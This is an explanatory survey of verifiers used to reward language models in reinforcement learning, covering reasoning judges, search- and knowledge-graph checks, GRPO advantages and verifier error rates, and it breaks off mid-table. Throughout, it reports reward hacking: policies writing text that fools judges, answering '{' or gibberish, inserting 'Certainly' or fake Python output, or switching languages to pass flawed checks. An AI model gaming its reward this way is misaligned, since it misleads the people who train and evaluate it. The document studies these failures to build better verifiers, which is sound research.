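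The examiner's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, and rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The judges' agreement on fixed outputs had not predicted this. The examiner gave high scores to policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, whose agreement was 85.9, but not to those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, whose agreement was 87.8. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average also gave better results than those that wrote 200 or 43.

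Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing the tasks and consistently wrote text that misled both the judge and the examiner into giving high scores. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the examiner's reasoning and probably copied its weaknesses. Judges trained by reinforcement learning without that imitation produced policies that scored well only with the judge used in training.

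The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6%, above the 85.2% for Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

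## Tools, search engines and knowledge graphs

A language-model judge can miss a false statement if it learned the same falsehood in training. Tools, search engines and knowledge graphs supply information from outside the judge. As in the Curie example, another component, in most cases a language model, usually has to decide what to look up and then compare the result with the output to reach a verdict.

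### The CRITIC loop

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has a language model do both jobs while correcting its own output. The model needs no training because a few worked examples in the prompt show it the procedure.

1. **Output.** The model answers the question from memory.
2. **Tool call.** It writes a query, and the software runs the query and adds the result to the text.
3. **Critique.** With the result in view, the model writes what is wrong with the answer.
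4. **Revision.** It writes a new answer based on the critique, and the loop returns to the tool call.

For factual questions, the tool was Google. The software opened the top page and passed on at most 400 characters of it. The loop of critique and correction ran for up to three rounds and ended early if two corrections in a row left the answer unchanged. For maths problems, the tool was a Python interpreter. For offensive text, it was Perspective, a Google service that scores toxicity. A typical critique was "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".

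Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools to measure their contribution. The next table gives ChatGPT's results, and each of the first two rows is an average over three datasets. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference.

| Task | First output | Loop without tool | Loop with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (F1) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Maths problems (accuracy) | 76.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
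| Chance of a toxic text among 25 | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Search accounts for most of the gain on factual questions. In maths, the interpreter added only 1.5 points to what the model gained by trying again without it. In the toxicity test, the loop revised texts until they scored well on Perspective, which also graded the final versions, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears, although it looks the most impressive of the three.

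The critiques were often wrong about which answers needed changing. When Gou and colleagues restricted revision to answers that were in fact wrong, the gain on factual questions rose from 7.7 points to 12.4, because revision no longer damaged answers that were already right. They also compared these revisions with generating new answers to the same questions and keeping the best. Revision gave 3.3 points more exact matches, so the critiques gave the model useful information beyond the fact that its answer was wrong.

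### What is behind a tool

*Search, Verify and Feedback* classifies tools as program-based and lists Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) among them. Quark trains GPT-2 to write less toxic text. The model writes continuations of a prompt, Perspective scores each from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic), and the software sorts them by score into five groups, each with its own marker token. The model learns to write text that fits each marker, and after training it is always given the marker for the least toxic group. The chance of at least one toxic text among 25 fell from 52.0% to 3.5%. Perspective again supplied both the reward and the test scores, but people also compared the texts, and they rated Quark's as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

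Perspective's scores come from a learned classifier, so the "Program" entry is wrong for this example. The *Quark* paper mostly calls Perspective an API (an interface through which one program uses another), although it also says Quark should improve as better toxicity classifiers appear. *Search, Verify and Feedback* itself calls toxicity classifiers model-based in its discussion of safety.

Google can change the model behind Perspective at any time, so Lu and colleagues note that they queried it between January and May 2022. Their policy also inherits Perspective's social biases. The "No" under extra training is true only in that developers who call Perspective do not have to train it themselves.

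Lu and colleagues used two other rewards in separate experiments. One came from DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text as positive or negative. The other discouraged repetition and was a plain formula:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } y}$$

An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ words. "The cat sat the cat sat" has five 2-grams, of which three are distinct, four 3-grams, of which three are distinct, and three 4-grams, all distinct. Its diversity is the product of these distinct fractions, 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. The diversity reward is the only program-based one of the three, and it would fit equally well in the row for rule-based checks. "Tool" describes how a developer gets access to a verifier, which can be either a formula or a neural network.

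### Checking a text claim by claim

A search engine is most useful for long answers, which usually mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies contained both supported and unsupported information. Their method therefore checks smaller units, which they call atomic facts. Later systems added the second of these steps:

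1. **Split the text into claims.** "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Paris" and "Marie Curie was born in 1867".
2. **Write a query for each claim,** such as "Marie Curie birthplace".
3. **Retrieve passages** from the web or a fixed collection. *FActScore* used Wikipedia.
4. **Judge support.** A language model reads the passages and the claim and answers "True" or "False".

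If $A_y$ is the list of claims in a text $y$ and $C$ is the source of evidence, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The first two sentences of the Curie response contain three claims: her birthplace, her year of birth and the year of her first Nobel Prize. Two are supported, so the score is 0.67. The formula weights every claim equally and assumes that the source does not contradict itself.

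Min and colleagues first had people check the claims, at a cost of $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them. The checkers found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. PerplexityAI thus still made many errors despite its access to a search engine. Its citations did not help to identify these errors, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had citations.

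A language model can replace human checkers only if it is given the evidence. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it accepted 82.1% of them, while people accepted 42.5%. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT accepted 47.6%. *FActScore* reports an error below 2% for its automatic method, but the best method depended on the model being checked, and the one that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. The reported error is also for the average score over many texts, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. They do not cancel out within a single response, which is what training rewards.

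SAFE, an evaluator from 2024, checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5 as its language model and combines precision (the share of claims that are supported) with recall (the number of supported facts relative to the number readers would want). Without recall, a text with only one supported fact would get a perfect score. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's original tests, 92.8%, but when 64 facts counted as complete, its combined score was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

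The choice of source affects "unsupported" verdicts more than "supported" ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. Its counts of supported claims per text correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. One likely reason is that "unsupported" covers both false claims and true ones that the source leaves out. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. For seven others, the relevant page did not mention something it probably would have mentioned if it were true.

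### Retrieved evidence as a reward

In 2025 two teams trained models on rewards from retrieved evidence but treated missing evidence in opposite ways. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, required support for every claim. They used VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds. They trained on roughly 4,000 prompts with four responses each. Checking these responses one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. Human checkers, at $4 per response, would have cost more than $60,000.

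If $F$ of the $T$ claims in a response have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term is the precision, with 1 added to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third comes from a language-model judge that compares the response with one from the untrained model. Setting the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to zero shows what each term does. The next table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the untrained model.

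| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers. In an early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he is an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Every claim was true, so checking them with a search engine could not reveal that the facts about immigration law were irrelevant. The judge could detect this because it compared the answer with the question.

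The verifier in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of support. It retrieves eight passages from web pages saved in advance, and the language model Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them without splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

The two tests fail in different ways when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the retrieved pages cover Curie's prizes but not her birth. A test for support rejects the true claim that she was born in Warsaw (a false negative), while a test for contradiction accepts the false claim that she was born in Paris (a false positive). If none of the pages is relevant, the contradiction test gives every response a 1, so the question neither improves nor harms the policy.

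The contradiction test performed better. Training with it reduced the share of false or unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% when VeriScore was the reward. The difference in general helpfulness was larger. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chatbot answers, hardly changed with the contradiction test (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore. This comparison may be unfair to the first team, because the VeriScore reward used here seems to lack their third term, which was meant to prevent this decline.

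A binary reward also did better than a more detailed one from the same verifier. When Qwen3-32B rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, some of the extra detail in its ratings reflected style, and the policy learned to write in the styles that scored highly.

The policy improved mostly by leaving things out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 and 8.6). It also learned to answer "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents the policy from declining every question, which would earn a perfect reward. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the answers became short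 and uninformative.

Some methods avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a policy for including facts from a list prepared in advance and for making claims that a reward model scores as truthful. The reward model estimates whether a claim falls within the original model's reliable knowledge. It is a model-based verifier and makes errors of its own.

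### From knowledge graphs to corrections

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a chain of triples forms a path through the graph. Looking up a triple is simpler than reading a web page because the fact is already isolated, but matching a sentence to the right triple is hard.

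*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents KGR, a method that uses a language model and Wikidata, a public knowledge graph related to Wikipedia. In one example, a user asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, and the model drafts the answer "Frédéric Chopin's father is Nicolas Chopin, he was born on June 17, 1771."

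1. **Claim extraction.** The language model splits the draft into two claims, one about who the father is and one about his birthday.
2. **Entity detection and retrieval.** It picks out the important entities, here the two Chopins, and the software fetches the triples around them.
3. **Fact selection.** There may be too many triples for one prompt, so the model reads them in batches and keeps the relevant ones, such as (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 15 April 1771).
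4. **Claim verification.** It compares each claim with these triples and suggests a correction.
5. **Retrofitting.** It rewrites the draft with the corrected date.

The question does not name Nicolas Chopin, so a system that looked up only the entities in the question could have missed this triple. Corrections can also make new errors visible. ChatGPT was asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. It answered that he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. The first round of correction changed Moscow to Rome. The statement about the capital had been correct for Moscow, but the answer now called Rome the capital of the Central Federal District. A second round changed the region to Lazio.

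*Search, Verify and Feedback*, which has the same lead authors, calls KGR verifier-guided in its overview table and verifier-aware in its text. Verifier-aware is correct under the paper's definitions, because the model reads the verdicts and revises its answer.

The next table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Guan and colleagues used about 50 questions from each dataset, so each question accounts for about two percentage points.

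| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no lookup | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| CRITIC with web search | 12.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| Graph lookup based on the question | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

KGR has a large lead only on Simple Question, whose questions come from another knowledge graph, Freebase, so a graph is likely to contain the answers. On the other two datasets, KGR leads the next-best method by at most one question. The experiment shows that a graph helps with questions a graph can answer, but it is too small to show that KGR is better than web search in general.

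Guan and colleagues also report that repeated rounds of CRITIC tended to make answers worse, because the search results differed each time, while KGR stayed stable. Gou and colleagues had found that more rounds generally helped, with most of the benefit in the first two or three. Different search software may explain the disagreement, since Guan and colleagues had to replace CRITIC's web crawler with one based on Bing.

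### Rewards from graph paths

A path through a graph can serve as a reference for a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), each training question comes with a correct answer $a^*$ and a correct path $P$. For a response with the reasoning $r$ and the answer $\hat{a}$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{bin}}(\hat{a}, a^*) + R_{\text{path}}(r, P)$$

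The first part checks the answer. The second measures how many of the words that name entities on the path also appear in the reasoning, and penalizes repetition so that the policy cannot score higher by repeating names. For the question about Alex Shevelev, the path would be (Alex Shevelev, place of death, Rome) and (Rome, capital of, Lazio). Reasoning that mentions Shevelev, Rome and Lazio covers the full path, while reasoning that goes through Moscow does not.

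This gives the policy some credit for intermediate steps without a process reward model. But the check covers only entities, not the relations between them. "Shevelev was born in Rome, the capital of Lazio" names every entity on the path, although the question was about where he died. The check can also give too little credit to sound reasoning that takes a different route to the answer.

### Gaps, outdated facts and mistaken identity

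If a knowledge graph has no triple for someone's place of death, the person may be alive, or nobody may have added the fact. Guan and colleagues found that relevant triples were often hard to find for HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles and not from a graph. In these cases the language model has to rely on its own memory, which the graph was supposed to check. Web pages cover more subjects, but they also contain less information about obscure ones, where models make the most mistakes. The share of ChatGPT's biographical claims that were supported fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the rarest.

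A verifier that relies on an outdated source can reject correct answers. If a company appoints a new chief executive in March and the graph still has the old one in June, a policy that names the new one contradicts the evidence. A live search engine reduces this problem but makes the verifier less repeatable. Gou and colleagues saved their search results so that every method would see the same pages, and Chen, Asai and colleagues saved theirs to speed up training. Saved pages also go out of date. A fixed source is better for some purposes. *HalluLens* uses one in its own test because it measures whether a model departs from its training data, not whether it knows the latest news.

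Entity confusion happens when the verifier looks up the wrong entity. Wikidata gives each entity its own identifier (Frédéric Chopin is Q1268), but the text contains only names and pronouns. If the verifier takes "he" in the draft about Chopin's father to mean the composer, it will retrieve the son's birthday and change the answer to a wrong date. Guan and colleagues traced most of KGR's failures to entity detection and fact selection. In their detection test, 45% of the entities the language model picked were right, and it found 60% of those it should have found. Combining it with two older programs raised the share found to 74% but lowered the share of picks that were right to 30%. Retrieving more triples involves a similar trade-off, because the useful ones become harder to pick out.

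### Retrieval and the complete verifier

The table in *Search, Verify and Feedback* lists search engines and knowledge graphs as program-based and their results as text only. These entries describe only retrieval, while the results of most verifiers in this section also depend on a further step.

| Verifier | Value or evidence | What gives the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | Web page, program output or toxicity score | Language model | Text |
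| Quark (toxicity) | None | Perspective's classifier | Score |
| VeriScore reward | Web pages | Language model, for each claim | Score |
| Contradiction test | Saved web pages | Language model | Binary |
| KGR | Triples | Language model | Text |
| Path reward | Stored path and answer | Matching program | Score |

Only the path reward is entirely program-based, and it works like a golden annotation with a rule. The tool row has a different fault, which is that its "Program" entry is correct only for tools such as calculators. Its four forms of result describe complete verifiers, since Perspective returns a usable score on its own.

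Retrieval can use a fixed program or a trained model. Chen, Asai and colleagues ranked passages with BM25, a formula based on word counts, whereas Min and colleagues used a neural network.

The "No" under extra training is also wrong for some complete verifiers. The original VeriScore uses language models fine-tuned to extract and verify claims. *Veri-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a claim verifier to search better. In one of its examples, about Olympic medals, a verifier trained only on a fixed dataset kept repeating the same general query and concluded that it lacked enough information. The verifier that had practised searching during training wrote a separate query for each part of the claim and reached the right verdict.

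Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, combine retrieval, a prompted judge and a trained component. Their verifier, GLEAN, checks diagnoses made by a language-model agent. It retrieves clinical guidelines for the proposed disease, and a language model estimates the probability $s_i$ that step $i$ of the agent's work follows them. In its simplest form, GLEAN adds these up on a logarithmic scale:

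$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}$$

Steps rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 contribute 2.20, 0 and 1.39, for a total of 3.58. A small statistical model, trained on diagnoses known to be right or wrong, then converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. When the judge had no guidelines, its totals did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. With the retrieved guidelines they did, although the guidelines alone could not have ranked the diagnoses. Using GLEAN to choose among several diagnoses raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%.

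## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of verifier

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, so training has to convert whatever a verifier returns into a reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then turns the rewards into the advantages described earlier. With $\mu$ for the group's average reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, an output with the reward $r_i$ has the advantage

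$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight outputs pass a binary check, each passing output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing output about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Binary results, scores, rankings and text

The next table applies the formula to other results for a group of eight. For the ranking, the rewards are evenly spaced.

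| Verifier's result | Advantages |
|---|---|
| One pass, seven fails | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| All pass or all fail | 0 |
| One score of 0.42, seven of 0.40 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Ranking without ties | Equal steps from +1.53 to −1.53 |

Scores can separate outputs that get the same result from a binary check, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores removes the scale, so a lead of 0.02 counts as much as being the only output to pass the check. This is useful if the 0.02 reflects better reasoning and harmful if it reflects style. A ranking also provides a training signal for every group, but it makes half of the outputs less probable even if all of them are right.

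*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward with a score from the same verifier. The policy wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal specification for all inputs. The verifier splits this check into proof obligations, such as showing that an array index is never out of range. The binary reward was 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. The score was the weighted share of obligations proved, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof.

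Two precautions make the score hard to exploit. The number of obligations is fixed before the policy starts, so adding easy ones does not raise the score. A program that weakens the specification loses a point and the bonus, so it scores below any partial proof that leaves the specification intact.

| Training of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model | Writing code and proof | Adding a proof to finished code |
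|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Score | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap in the first task to groups in which every attempt fails, where only the score distinguishes a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the problems in both tasks, and it is unclear why such groups would matter so much more in one. The first task also used a helper model to complete proofs, and the helper in the binary run was trained on binary rewards. But training with the score reached 88.7% even without a helper, so the form of the reward accounts for most of the gap.

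Finer-grained scores do not always train a better policy. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check facts, its yes-or-no verdicts trained a better policy than its ratings from 0 to 10. Part of the variation in those ratings came from style, whereas the number of proved obligations measures progress on the task.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) adds a reward model's scores to a rule's verdicts, so outputs with the same verdict can get different rewards. The combination beat either one alone on maths problems that were easy to check, hard to check, or a mixture of the two. This is weaker evidence about form, because the rule and the reward model also differ in source. The evidence on rankings has the same problem. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) got better results from a language model's comparisons of several outputs than from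 rules or ordinary reward-model scores, but they changed the verifier along with the form.

Text cannot enter the formula directly. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), the policy reads a critique, revises its answer, and learns from both the first attempt and the revision. The paper compares three kinds of text on problems that a Qwen2.5-7B model still failed after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model revised its solution successfully 2.09% of the time when told only that it was wrong, which is roughly the information a reward of 0 carries. Adding the correct answer did not help (1.98%), but a step-by-step critique raised the rate to 36.47%, although only about 60% of these critiques were valid.

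### Rules with a model as back-up

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested rule-based and model-based verifiers, first on fixed answers and then as rewards in training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and used GPT-4o to label them, after finding that its labels closely matched those of two people. They later added a science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. The next table gives the recall of three rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model.

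| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 everywhere, but recall was lower for stronger policies, because they solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. A checker that works well at the start of a project may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policies improve.

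As a remedy, Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid like the one in *TinyV*, where a language model re-examines only the answers that the rule rejects. On DeepscaleR, adding a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 but lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

Fine-tuning this back-up model on about 20,000 verification examples raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the answers that the rule had rejected. Despite these gains, it was not a better verifier than the original model in the training runs with Qwen2.5-7B.

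| Verifier in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then general model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The first two columns are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so the figures don't show the worst of what happened with the fine-tuned model. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the reward from the verifier suddenly rose, while the reward as measured by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with a long string of gibberish. In one case the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{".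 The verifier treated this as the set {0.3} and accepted it, on the grounds that a set with one number is equivalent to that number.

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted 18.8% of them on average. The general model it was fine-tuned from accepted 12.3%, so it had the same weakness, but the policy did not exploit it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover it.

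Two verifiers from the xVerify family accepted only 0.1% and 0.4% of the worthless answers. They are discriminative, so they give a verdict directly, whereas the other models are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. With the larger xVerify model as the back-up, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, slightly above the 20.4% of the hybrid with the general model.

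This seems to contradict the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, in which policies learned to fool the judges that gave scores without reasoning. Those judges assessed open-ended answers without a reference answer, whereas xVerify only decides whether two answers match. Direct verdicts may be safer only for narrow comparisons like this one. The evidence for xVerify in training also comes from a single run.

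Extra training of the verifier does not determine whether reward hacking occurs either. xVerify and the open 1.5-billion-parameter model general-verifier are both fine-tuned for verification, and neither led to reward hacking in these runs.

### Answers that rules can hardly check

A stronger verifier matters most when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues built a training set of 248,000 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on it with each of three verifiers, then repeated the experiment on DeepscaleR, where most answers are numbers or short expressions. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 on their benchmarks.

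| Verifier in training | DeepscaleR | Complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (prompted) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepscaleR the choice of verifier hardly mattered. On the complicated answers, training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before. OpenAI's o3 graded some of the benchmarks and might favour a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, but the verifiers rank in the same order on AIME 2024, whose answers are whole numbers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 12.5% before training, and afterwards it was 22.7% with GPT-OSS-120B, 5.5% with the rule-based verifier and 0.4% with general-verifier.

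The failure is surprising because general-verifier had looked adequate on fixed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the verifiers on 168 cases where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed. General-verifier agreed with human labels 83% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 95% and Math-Verify 6%. Math-Verify's score is much lower here than on ordinary answers because of the way these cases were selected. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in another study, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse and judges with 92% or more improved it.

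General-verifier helped in Huang and colleagues' runs, where it received only the answers that a rule had rejected, and most of the answers were simpler. So a verifier's usefulness in training depends on the problems and its place in the system, as well as on the verifier model itself.

### The factor J

Errors weaken the training signal even if the policy never learns to exploit them. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate (the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output) and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate (the chance that it rejects a correct one). With a binary reward, a correct output earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is known as Youden's index:

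$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large group, the average advantage of correct outputs therefore exceeds that of wrong outputs by $J/\sigma$.

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong outputs ($\rho^+ = 0.05$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($\rho^- = 0.10$) has $J = 0.85$. If the policy is right 25% of the time, the verifier accepts $0.90 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 26.25\%$ of its outputs, so $\sigma = \sqrt{0.2625 \times 0.7375} = 0.44$ and the gap is $J/\sigma = 1.93$. The next table compares this verifier with three others.

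| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | +1.45 | −0.48 | 1.93 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.45 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model a whole training run. If $p$ is the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong and $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ changes over time as

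$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong outputs become rarer until they disappear, and a smaller positive $J$ only slows this down. When $J = 0$, nothing changes on average, and when $J$ is negative, wrong outputs become more common until they replace the correct ones. The equation also gives no change when $p = 1$, so a policy that never solves a problem cannot learn to solve it this way, however good the verifier is.

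Experiments with random errors partly agree with the theoretical model. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. When half of the questions had reversed rewards, so that $J$ was 0, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn.

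Other results fit the model less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4. In a study that limited both the length of training and how far the policy could move from its starting point, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The model's prediction of eventual recovery assumes unlimited training and no restriction on how far the policy can move.

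False negatives and false positives also have different effects in practice. At $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study on GSM8K that found false negatives more damaging.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

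The derivation of $J$ assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to be accepted. Real verifiers tend to accept particular kinds of wrong output, and the policy can learn to produce more of them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly. They added one flaw at a time to the grader and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

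| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
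| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the policy could stop using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning longer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector give the wrong result.

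Predictable false positives did lasting harm. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, so its false-positive rate was close to 1, $J$ was almost 0, and learning stopped. Models trained with the "Certainly" flaw started their answers with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. Those trained with the "python" flaw wrote text that looked like a program and then made up its output.

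$J$ cannot predict the collapse in the "python" runs, because a verifier whose only errors are false positives has $J = 1 - \rho^+$, which is never negative. The verifier's average error rate is also not very informative at the start of training, when few outputs contain the trigger.

Egashira and colleagues propose a better predictor, the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage, according to the perfect grader, of the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose two of eight outputs are right and three contain the trigger. If one of those three is right, the conditional advantage is $(1.73 - 0.58 - 0.58)/3 = 0.19$. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, including these four:

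| Trigger | Outputs with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
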